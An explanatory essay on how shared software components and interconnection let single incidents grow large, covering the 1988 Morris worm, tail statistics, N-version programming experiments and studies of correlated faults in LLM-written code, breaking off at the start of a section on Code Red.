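# How single software incidents grew through monoculture and interconnection

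## How a shared component turns separate failures into one large one

Organisations as different as hospitals, airlines and banks often use the same operating system, security product or cloud provider, and a fault in any one of these can stop them all at once. Such failures go back at least to 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread across the early internet. Later examples include the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017; the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty update to a security product crashed Windows computers around the world; and the worms that spread through shared software packages in 2026.

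Insurers and officials usually discuss such events as "systemic cyber risk", but the term has no agreed definition. Forscey, Bateman and colleagues (2022), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, compared the definitions then in use. The US cybersecurity agency focuses on threats to functions the nation depends on, while the European Systemic Risk Board focuses on threats to markets and the wider economy. Many insurers focus on losses too large and too correlated to insure. Two industry reports, from 2017 and 2019, stated that no cyber event had yet been systemic.

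Plainer terms avoid that dispute. An *incident* is one event with one cause, such as an attack, an exploited flaw or a faulty update, however many victims it has. A bad update that takes down ten thousand companies is therefore one incident, while unrelated data thefts are counted separately. The *scale* of an incident is its size on a stated measure, such as machines, organisations, records or money. An incident can be large on one measure and small on another, as when a worm reaches many machines but costs each owner very little. *Frequency* is the number of incidents in a period, and *severity* is how large each one is.

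### A thousand firms

Suppose first that a thousand firms each have a 1% chance of a serious software failure in any given year, and that the failures are independent, meaning a failure at one firm doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. The expected number of failures in a year is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, and most years have between 7 and 13 failures. Twenty or more failures occur in about one year in 300, and thirty or more in about one year in five million.

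If all thousand firms instead depend on a single component with the same 1% chance of failing, and every firm fails when it does, the average is still 10 failures a year. But on average, one year in a hundred has a thousand failures and the other 99 have none. An economy with ten rival components, each used by a hundred firms, falls between these extremes.

| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Standard deviation | Chance of a year with no failures | Chance that 100 or more firms fail | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
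|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm separate | 10 | 3.1 | 1 in 23,000 | practically zero | practically zero |
| Ten components, 100 firms on each | 10 | 31 | 90% | about 10% | practically zero |
| One component for all | 10 | 99.5 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

Sharing a component doesn't change the average number of failures, but it does change the *tail* of the distribution, which contains the rare, largest outcomes. No single firm can see this from its own risk, because its chance of failure is 1% in every row. The difference affects whoever has to deal with all the failures at once, such as an insurer that covers all thousand firms. Incidents have become less frequent, dropping from about ten a year to one a century, but each now affects a thousand firms instead of one. Someone who watched the single-component economy for ten years would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and might well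 conclude that the component was perfect.

Real firms share only some of their risks. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) models this for an insurer with 200 policyholders, each with a 20% chance of losing $1 million in a period. The expected total is $40 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is under $6 million and a total of $100 million is out of the question. The paper then adds a common event, such as a newly discovered flaw in standard software, that determines part of each firm's risk without changing the expected total. When the common event determines 30% of each firm's risk, the insurer faces a real possibility of losing $100 million, more than twice what it would collect in premiums if it charged only the expected loss.

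The thousand firms on one component form a *monoculture*, biologists' word for a population of a single organism. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), a report on a workshop for the US Air Force, defines a software monoculture as an environment in which most systems "run apparently identical software components for some or all services". Because the definition includes systems that share components for only some services, firms whose computers look quite different can still be a monoculture with respect to a flaw in one small piece of ready-made code that they all use.

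The shared component may be more reliable than the separate ones, although the example assumes they are equally reliable. The Air Force wanted virtually the same software on all its new desktop machines, and the workshop backed the plan because experts can set up one configuration with great care, whereas in a varied fleet somebody will almost certainly have set up some machine badly. Welburn (2020), in *Systemic cyber risks*, similarly accepts that cloud services are probably more secure than what most customers could run for themselves. He compares them to the bundled mortgage securities of the 2008 financial crisis, which lowered the risk from small and moderate shocks but raised it for large ones that hit many mortgages together. Both effects can occur in the example of the thousand firms. If the shared component has only a 0.5% chance of failing each year, the average falls to 5 failures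 a year, but all thousand firms still go down together in one year out of two hundred, on average.

However, a popular component may attract more attempted attacks than an obscure one of the same quality. When millions of machines have the same remotely exploitable flaw, attacking each additional victim takes very little extra effort. Forscey and colleagues argue that this rewards operations designed to catch as many victims as possible.

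### A flaw everywhere at once, or a failure that travels

In a *common-mode failure*, several systems fail together from one shared cause. *Heartbleed as Metaphor*, by the security specialist Dan Geer in Lawfare, quotes two examples from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The simple one is computers that rely on a single source of power or cooling. The more insidious one is a design fault that makes redundant copies of the same program fail under the same conditions.

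A shared flaw undermines the usual reasoning about backups. If two independent systems each have a 1% chance of failing, both fail together one time in 10,000. But two copies of a program with the same flaw fail together whenever something triggers it, so the backup gives no protection against that flaw. After the CrowdStrike outage, Geer (2024) went further in *It Is Time to Act*, arguing that in a large system, redundant components make a random fault less likely to become global but an intentional fault more likely to. A disk that wears out doesn't cause other disks to fail, but an attacker who finds a way into one copy of a program can use it to get into the others.

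Common-mode failure can occur in systems that are not connected to each other. A program that mishandles a certain date will fail on that date in every office that runs it, even one with no network.

Other failures spread from one system to another through *interconnection*, the links between systems, which may be networks, suppliers or pieces of software. Welburn's model case is the 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that ran part of the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. The attackers flooded Dyn with traffic, and users could no longer reach Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and many other sites. The model case for common causes is WannaCry, which exploited a flaw in Windows.

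The two routes can look alike, since one could also describe Dyn as a component that all those websites shared. What separates the cases is the place of the fault. Each computer that WannaCry entered had the flaw itself. Dyn's customers had working systems that had lost a service, and it would have made no difference if every one of them had run different software. Variety among the victims can limit a common-mode failure; against a failure that travels, a victim needs a second supplier or some way to do without the first. (The vocabulary is a trap here: Forscey and colleagues use "contagion" for identical copies that fail together, although in ordinary speech the word suggests spread from one victim to the next.)

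As Geer observes, dependence is transitive, so a firm that depends on a supplier also depends on the supplier's suppliers, usually without knowing who they are. Welburn and other researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, tried to measure how far this dependence reaches. They mapped commercial ties among American companies and took the thousand top firms one at a time. For each, they imagined a loss equal to 1% of its revenue and followed that loss to the firm's suppliers and customers, then to theirs, and so on. A loss at Amazon did the most estimated damage to the whole economy, and most of the other firms near the top of the ranking were not banks. The exercise traces goods and services, so it is only an indirect guide to how a software failure would spread.

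Many large incidents grow through both monoculture and interconnection. A worm needs a flaw shared by many machines and a network that joins them, and it uses each machine it takes over to attack others. Geer (2003), in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, argued that such spread is easiest when all platforms are exactly alike, because the attacking program then only has to find machines it has not yet reached. Accidents can also involve both. In August 2007 the internet telephone service Skype, which had 220 million subscribers, failed for two days. According to Perrow (2008), in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, so many of its users had downloaded the same batch of Windows updates at the same time that Skype's servers overloaded, which exposed a bug that had lain dormant for four years. The overload came from millions of identical computers doing the same thing at once, not from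 a fault in the updates.

### Tight coupling

How far a failure spreads depends largely on how much time and slack there is between one step and the next. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents around this idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow calls a system *tightly coupled* when one failure triggers the next before anyone can step in. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's later summary, lists the signs: nobody can delay the process, the steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and the only spare parts and safety margins are those the designers planned in advance. A dam is tightly coupled because the failure of one part brings down others and nobody can isolate it. A university is loosely coupled because somebody else can take an absent teacher's class, and students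 can take many courses in a different order.

Perrow paired coupling with a second property, *interactive complexity*, which means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned. He held that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems with both properties. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* calls this view unnecessarily pessimistic about what safety engineering can do. Coupling is a useful concept whichever side is right.

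The Facebook outage of October 2021, which Forscey and colleagues describe, was tightly coupled throughout. A mistaken command during routine maintenance disconnected all the company's data centres. Its name servers then automatically stopped announcing Facebook's location on the internet, and the network failure kept engineers from reaching the machines they had to repair, even in person. Billions of people lost the service for about six hours. By contrast, a telecommunications failure in September 1991 cut off New York's air traffic control centre from every pilot under its control. According to Perrow, the pilots tried other frequencies until they reached a working centre, and then diverted. Airlines cancelled more than 400 flights, but no aircraft crashed, because planes can wait, land elsewhere and, in daylight and good weather, keep clear of one another by sight.

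Perrow came to think that the world had more slack than many people feared. At the start of 2000, programs that stored years as two digits failed in many places despite a huge repair effort, but Perrow notes that the failures stayed isolated. In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2011) asked why the dominance of Windows, then on about 90% of computers by his figure, had not caused vastly more damage. He answered that the operating system is only one layer. Machines with the same Windows sat behind different firewalls, ran different antivirus programs and used different servers, so an attack that worked on one often failed on the next.

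The number of users of a component thus limits how large an incident can become, and most incidents stay well below that limit. Scheuermann argues in *Cyber Risks, Systemic Risks, and Cyber Insurance* that an incident might come close to it when the systems in a network are alike, they depend on one another, and problems spread between them too fast for anyone to contain.

### The tail

A few software components run on hundreds of millions of machines, and most run on very few. If any of them can fail, the sizes of incidents are likely to be just as uneven. Böhme and colleagues cite a collection of 994 cyber losses between 1971 and 2009, with a median of $1.9 million, a mean of $40.5 million and a maximum of $13.3 billion. In such data, a few outliers account for so much of the total that the typical loss is a poor guide to it.

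The usual mathematical description of such a tail is the Pareto distribution. For incidents above some threshold size *u*, the chance that an incident's size X exceeds *x* is

P(X > x) = (x/u)^−α, for x ≥ u.

The exponent α is the *tail index*, and a smaller α means that very large incidents are more likely. With α = 2, one incident in a hundred is more than ten times the threshold size. With α = 1 it is one in ten, and with α = 0.5 nearly one in three. For incidents more than a thousand times the threshold, the proportions are one in a million, one in a thousand and one in 32. For the independent firms, by contrast, the probability fell from one in 300 for a year with twenty failures to one in five million for a year with thirty.

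When α is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average. In practice, the average of the incidents on record never settles, because sooner or later a new one outweighs most of what came before. The formula must break down at some size, since no worm can infect more machines than exist. Geer writes in *A Rubicon* that under a heavy tail most days get better and better, while "some days will be worse than ever before seen". Estimates of α for real incidents depend a good deal on whether one measures them in records or money.

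The formula implies that among *n* incidents, just one can be expected to exceed a size of u × n^(1/α). If α = 1, doubling the number of incidents roughly doubles the size of the largest, even though nothing about the individual incidents has changed. A run of record-breaking incidents may therefore mean only that there are more incidents. If the largest incidents grow while the number of incidents stays level, the distribution has probably changed, either because α fell or because incidents became larger in general. More sharing and interconnection could be the reason.

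Observers disagree about whether major incidents are getting larger. In 2022, Forscey and colleagues predicted that they would probably keep getting larger and more damaging if existing trends continued. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, written after four costly events between May 2023 and the CrowdStrike outage, found that catastrophes had become smaller but seemingly more frequent. The question for the record since 1988 is whether the largest incidents grew even where incidents did not become more frequent.

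## The Morris worm, 1988

In the autumn of 1988 the internet was a research network of about 60,000 computers at universities, government laboratories, military sites and some companies, and no single organisation managed it. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, spent part of October writing the worm now named after him. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor the network's security was. He released the worm on 2 November from a machine at MIT to disguise where it came from.

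Researchers at Xerox had built worms about ten years earlier, but those did useful jobs across several machines and did not break into anything. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) described Morris's program as the first to spread by itself over a network and affect computers throughout the United States. Many accounts from the time call the program a virus.

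### The night of 2 November

In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) assembled a chronology from e-mails and public postings. The worm was running at Cornell by about 5 p.m. Eastern time, and by 6.30 an infected machine in Pittsburgh had passed it to the RAND Corporation. By midnight it had reached Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton, an Army laboratory and many other sites. By 4 a.m. about 1,000 computers had the worm, as Clifford Stoll of Harvard estimated at the post-mortem meeting six days later.

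The worm destroyed no files, but infected machines slowed down and some stopped. On a gateway machine, the queue of programs waiting for the processor was normally below 10 at night. The queue reached 100 at the University of Utah, and Princeton's main computer crashed with 68 programs waiting. At 7.30 the next morning Spafford, who worked at Purdue University, found the machines there too overloaded to show his e-mail, which included a warning about the worm. He suspected a hardware fault and asked for a restart.

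A friend of Morris's at Harvard had posted an anonymous warning at 3.34 a.m., with instructions for stopping the worm, but overloaded machines and networks delayed it for more than a day. Many administrators shut down e-mail because the worm seemed to arrive that way. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), by two members of the MIT team that analyzed the worm, calls this a serious mistake. The worm had other ways in, and a site without e-mail could neither receive the repairs nor pass them on to the sites that got their mail through it. The Facebook outage of 2021 also obstructed its own repair.

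Berkeley programmers posted a first fix just before 6 a.m., but it dealt only with the mail program. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory installed the fix on one machine, reconnected it and saw the worm come back through a second flaw. A Berkeley researcher identified that flaw at about 8 a.m. and e-mailed his colleagues, who didn't read the message for more than 12 hours. On Thursday evening Purdue published a way to block the worm by creating a directory with the name it needed for its own file, and Berkeley posted repairs for both flaws. Most sites were free of the worm by Friday evening.

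### Four ways in

One of the flaws was in *sendmail*, the program that delivered e-mail. Its testing option, which many suppliers left switched on, let a sender address a message to a set of commands instead of a person, and the receiving machine ran them. The other was in *finger*, a service for looking up a user's full name or telephone extension. It set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request but never checked the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the excess overwrote other memory in a way that gave the worm control.

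The worm's other two methods exploited habits more than programming errors. Any user could read the file of encrypted passwords, so the worm encrypted its own guesses and looked for matches. It first tried simple variations on the user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the machine's spelling dictionary. Spafford heard from some sites that this broke over half of their passwords. Many machines also kept lists of other machines whose users could log in without a password, and the worm used these lists to spread quickly through a local network once it had entered one computer.

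### The reinfection rule

Morris didn't want several copies on the same machine, because they would slow it down and give the worm away. Copies therefore checked for one another, and when two met, one was supposed to quit. But an administrator could have made a copy quit by running a dummy program that posed as another copy. To get around this, Morris made one copy in seven skip the check and keep running, according to Spafford's (1988) analysis of the code, *The Internet Worm Program*.

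One in seven was far too many, because Morris had underestimated how often copies would attack the same machine. One computer in the University of Chicago's physics department recorded more than 225 attempts between midnight and 7.30 a.m., all from machines at Cornell. If every attempt had succeeded, about 32 copies (225 ÷ 7) would have stayed permanently.

Errors in the program added to the load. A copy due to quit still worked through part of its password list first, and a copy that got no timely answer to its check never quit. A machine already running many copies was slow to answer, so it was more likely to keep the next one. Each copy also attacked other computers separately. Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload, while Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the faulty timing. All three agree that the worm spread faster than Morris expected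 and that the overload exposed it. A worm with a working check might have spread less conspicuously and lasted longer.

### The machines that escaped

The worm carried two ready-made versions of itself, one for Sun 3 workstations and one for VAX computers. Both needed Berkeley Unix, the version of the operating system distributed by the University of California, Berkeley, or a close relative of it. Infected machines attacked the University of Pennsylvania 210 times in 12 hours, but none of its computers was susceptible. Eichin and Rochlis observed that most computers on the network were never in danger, even though the worm attacked the internet's most widespread operating system on its two most popular types of machine. They compared this to genetic diversity and concluded that a wider variety of software was probably good.

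The monoculture in this case was narrower than Unix as a whole. The General Accounting Office's 1989 report to Congress, *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management*, cites a Berkeley researcher's estimate that about three-quarters of the computers on the internet ran some version of Unix. That would be about 45,000 machines, and even the highest common estimate of infections, 6,000, is less than one in seven of them. Both the version of Unix and the way people set up their machines mattered a great deal. The then-current release of Ultrix, the VAX manufacturer's own Unix, had neither of the two flaws. MIT's Project Athena had switched off the testing option in *sendmail*, and the worm infected none of its production servers, although it did infect several private workstations and development machines.

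The other machines also escaped partly because of Morris's choices. The worm's loader had room for 20 files but carried only three. The *finger* attack worked only on VAX machines, but Spafford reports that a version for Suns would have taken only hours to write. A more thorough attacker could have reached more kinds of computer, with extra work for each. Using a different kind of computer also did not protect people from being disconnected. At MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, people with non-Unix machines lost their network when colleagues switched off equipment to contain the worm. The Defense Communications Agency blocked e-mail between the military network and the main research network for nearly a day.

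Spafford rejected more varied software as a remedy. He argued that incompatible systems would not stop a determined attacker and would leave fewer people with the knowledge to fight the next attack. The response to the worm gives this argument some support, because programmers at MIT, Berkeley and Purdue could all work on the same code and share what they found. Variety also made flaws harder to patch. A major supplier told GAO that it sold three or four kinds of computer, each with several versions of Unix, and so had to prepare about 12 different patches for each flaw. More than a month after the worm, several suppliers had reportedly still not supplied patches for the two flaws. Uniform software thus let the worm spread further but also made the repair easier, and nobody at the time measured which effect was greater.

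### The guess behind 6,000

The worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 computers, or 10% of the internet. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* still repeated the figure in 2015. It goes back to a television crew's visit to MIT on the evening of 3 November. Two of the university's computing managers told the crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected an estimated 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. The 60,000 came from a talk at an engineering meeting the month before, and Eichin and Rochlis admit that the 10% was "a pure guess". Reporters applied MIT's 10% to the whole network, and many printed the result without explaining it, some as "at least 6,000".

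GAO pointed out that sites differed in their proportion of vulnerable machines, so even an exact count at MIT would have been a poor guide to the rest of the network. There was no official count. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and Spafford put the share below 5%, or fewer than 3,000 machines.

The lower estimates have problems too. One message from Stanford reported that the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that is right, Stanford alone had more than 1,250 infections, and the bottom of the Harvard range is too low. The evidence allows little more precision than 2% to 10% of the network, so any comparison with the share that later incidents reached should use that range.

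The cost estimates are weaker still, since they depend on both the number of machines and staff time that few sites reported. The Harvard researcher's estimate ranged from $100,000 to $10 million. NASA's Ames Research Center put its loss at $72,500 and Livermore estimated $100,000, mostly for staff time, so their combined losses exceed the bottom of that range. The Second Circuit put the cost per installation at between $200 and more than $53,000. The trade paper Network World estimated that downtime cost $98 million, or over $16,000 for each of 6,000 machines, most of which were out of order for two days or less.

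Multiplying infected machines by an average cost would not give a reliable total either, because sites with hardly any infections also spent heavily. The worm attacked only one or two computers at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, but the laboratory estimated that it spent 500 working hours on the incident.

### What the worm changed

An informal network of Unix experts had defeated the worm, largely by telephoning and e-mailing people they already knew. Those at the post-mortem meeting on 8 November asked for something more dependable, including a coordination centre and a response team. On 14 November, according to Claims Journal, a senior official of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had founded the internet's forerunner, agreed with the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to set up a team in Pittsburgh. (Spafford says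 that a separate break-in on 29 November prompted the decision, but by these dates the plan was already two weeks old.)

In December, DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) and named the worm as an example of the threats the team would handle. DARPA argued that the internet had too many kinds of system for any organisation to keep experts on all of them, so CERT would coordinate specialists elsewhere. Several other teams offering 24-hour help soon followed.

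A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which GAO had warned in 1989 was untried against programs of this kind. His conviction is usually described as the first under that law. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, he argued that the prosecution should have had to prove that he meant to cause a loss. The Second Circuit ruled that intentionally entering the computers without authorisation was enough. This matters for self-spreading programs because they can do far more damage than the author planned.

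Because of the worm, many people also came to believe that a single program could disable a network. This belief was based more on what a similar program might do than on what the worm had done. Experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files, or altered them unnoticed for weeks. Eichin and Rochlis thought it would not be hard to write a program that crashed two-thirds of the Sun workstations on the internet.

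The network itself kept working, although traffic from the worm slowed it down. MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, and used them to exchange code while they analysed the worm. Many of the sites that dropped off the network had disconnected themselves, and some were still offline more than three weeks later because of doubts about their security.

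## Experiments on whether separately written programs fail independently

Many computers escaped the Morris worm because they ran software without the flaws it exploited. But programs that different people write for the same job can still contain the same mistakes. Since the 1970s, engineers had been asking how often this happens, because some hoped to combine several ordinary programs into very reliable aircraft controls and railway signals.

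Because a backup copy of a program has the same faults as the original, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his colleagues proposed *N-version programming* from 1977. Separate teams write N programs from the same specification, all N run on the same inputs, and a voter selects the majority answer.

If the versions fail independently, combining them makes failure much less likely. Suppose each version fails on one input in a thousand (p = 0.001). A system of three versions fails when at least two of them fail. The probability of this is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about three in a million. With five versions, the probability of system failure is about one in a hundred million.

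Aviation had a particular need for such numbers because American regulators expect a critical system on an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which nobody can confirm by testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that to be 99% confident of an average of 100,000 hours between failures, engineers need about 460,000 hours of testing without a failure. For an average of a billion hours, the test would last more than 500,000 years. Engineers could avoid such a test by multiplying the failure rates of several less reliable versions, but only if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't confirm independence at such levels either.

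Avizienis suggested in 1984 that voting might let developers skip some of the usual testing. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310 and the railway signals around Gothenburg. The signals turned red if the two programs disagreed.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read up to 100 simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions, most of them geometrical, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any textbook but were not allowed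 to consult one another.

Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the tests wouldn't filter the same faults out of all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million such inputs corresponded to about 20 years of real use.

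The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, the worst was right on 99% of the inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Given each program's own failure rate, independence implies only about 126 such inputs. The test statistic was

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where K is the number of inputs with joint failures, n is the number of tests, and P is the chance under independence that two or more programs fail on the same input. Any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and z was 100.51.

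Programs from the two universities also failed together, so a shared education at one university does not explain the result. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them, although the Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

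Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding, since the specification was clear on both points. Experience did not prevent shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several.

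They concluded only that independence had failed for this one problem, and that engineers should wait for more evidence before using N-version programming where lives were at stake.

### The dispute with UCLA

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

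The critics mainly complained that the experiment had been a classroom exercise with too little testing and too short a specification, and that a proper N-version process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. In one of Kelly's experiments, the average program failed on 27% of inputs, though he may have chosen unusually hard ones. They also argued that UCLA's latest specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for their own, because it dictated algorithms and data structures, which left its programmers less room to differ.

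The critics also said their own results were different. They had removed 82 faults from the six programs in their latest experiment before accepting them, and only one pair of those faults was identical. But that count doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the published papers did not report how often that happened.

Joseph objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the faulty versions agree. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no result has failed too. Joseph's objection has some merit where there is a safe fallback, such as Gothenburg's red signals, but an aircraft's flight controls can't stop safely.

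The best evidence against the critics came from a NASA experiment that tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. The programmers followed a method close to UCLA's, and Kelly himself belonged to the group that analysed the results. That group, too, rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how this could happen even when the teams have no contact at all. Some inputs are hard for nearly everybody. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write to a specification that fail on input x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this becomes

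P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The last step follows from the definition of variance. The first term, (E[θ])², would be the result if the programs failed independently. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each hard input makes 10% of programs fail, and that no program fails on the rest. The average program then fails on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on 0.1² × 0.01 = 0.0001 of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. When the first program fails, the input must be hard, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 0.1% to 10%.

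The table compares this case with full independence and with identical copies of one program.

| Case | One program fails, per million inputs | Two fail together | Majority of three fails | Largest share of programs that one input defeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence: θ = 0.001 on every input | 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Hard inputs: θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs | 1,000 | 100 | 280 | 10% |
| Identical copies: θ = 1 on 0.1% of inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

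With hard inputs, voting among three versions cuts failures by a factor of 3.6, instead of the more than 300 expected if versions failed independently. In a similar example by Eckhardt and Lee, it took 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, while five would have been enough with independent failures. If more than half of all programs fail on certain inputs, adding versions to the vote makes the wrong result more likely on those inputs.

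Voting helps a single user who runs several versions, but the last column matters more for the size of an incident across many users. If different organisations run different programs, an input that triggers a fault stops only the organisations whose program contains that fault. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, no input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail, and only two inputs in a million made that many fail. If all 27 had been copies of one program, every failure would have occurred in all of them. Separately written programs can therefore keep incidents much smaller even when their failures are far from independent.

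Attackers, however, can search for the inputs that defeat the most programs. A request like the 536 bytes that the Morris worm sent to *finger* would hardly ever come up in ordinary use. Random testing therefore probably understates how many programs an attacker could defeat at once.

### Forcing the versions to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own θ, and for one program from method A and one from method B,

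P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. In the example above, if the 1% of inputs that are hard for method A are all easy for method B and vice versa, the two programs never fail together, which is better than independence. If half of the hard inputs are the same for both, joint failures are 50 times as likely as under independence, instead of 100 times.

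There is little sign of negative correlation in real projects. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the correlation was positive in Knight and Leveson's data, and the one negative example came from a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. They add that a method that produces very different errors may also produce more of them, which can cancel the benefit.

Airbus put separately written programs in the A320. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations in which software and system engineers catch mistakes in the requirements.

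### Several versions or one good one

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, compared using several ordinary versions with putting all the effort into a single version. He accepted that versions don't fail independently, but concluded that using several is still clearly better than using even one state-of-the-art program, especially where failures are expensive.

Knight and Leveson's data give him some support. On average, a vote among three of their programs failed one-nineteenth as often as a single program. Independent failures would have reduced the failure rate by a factor of more than 600, but few other techniques can be expected to achieve even a factor of 19. Some groups of three, however, were less reliable than some of the single programs.

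Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs improved. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, tested this by removing the least reliable of the 27 programs one at a time. The factor of 19 fell to 7 after four removals, then climbed unevenly to 92 after fifteen. In the NASA data, the factor ranged from 2 to 64 under different test conditions and was lowest where the single programs were most reliable, the opposite of what Hatton expected. They concluded that developers can't tell in advance whether extra versions will be worth the money.

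### Programs written by language models

Language models have since made extra versions very easy to produce. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems. For each problem, each model wrote five programs for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles, about 200,000 programs in all. The team discarded those that failed any of three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest.

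Average reliability, measured by whether a program or group passed every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five. Five versions achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and only 24% if they all came from the same model. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and varying the prompt made almost no difference.

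No combination beat the best single model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS reached 0.98 alone, while the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. This result favours using one good version over combining several, provided the developer knows which one is good.

The team also read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, which asked how values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most contained the same mistake: they relied on overall figures such as the grid's size and ignored its layout. Programs that appear to fail in different ways can thus result from the same misunderstanding, as Knight and Leveson had also noticed.

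These results may not carry over to better models. The twelve models tested did not include the largest ones, and the team left out problems that the models found very easy or very hard. The stronger models in the test failed in more distinctive ways, but Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites evidence that models' mistakes generally become more alike as the models improve. The least correlated pair captured 69% of the possible gain with five versions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 23 models and five coding-agent systems, also found correlated faults, but voting among three versions still improved reliability on average.

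Ghanem applies Littlewood and Miller's formula to a model that writes code and another that checks it. If b(x) is the chance that the writer introduces a flaw on task x, and t(x) is the chance that the checker misses it, a flaw gets through with probability E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t). Ghanem expects the covariance to be higher when both models come from the same family, and warns that models from different companies may still share blind spots if they were trained on the same public code. Conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs don't have those blind spots, but they cover only certain kinds of fault.

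## Code Red, Slammer and the mail worms, 1999 to 2004

An attacker who has found an input that exploits a flaw in a program still has to find the machines that run it. The Morris worm got addresses from the computers it had already entered. By 2001 the internet had so many machines that a worm could try addresses at random, and how fast it spread depended directly on how many machines shared the flaw.

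### How a scanning worm grows

Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server program. Each infected machine ran 99 parallel tasks that tried random internet addresses. The first version appeared in mid-July 2001. Every copy of it started its random number generator from the same values, so all copies tried the same addresses in the same order and the worm spread slowly. A corrected version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July and stopped at midnight, as it was designed to do.

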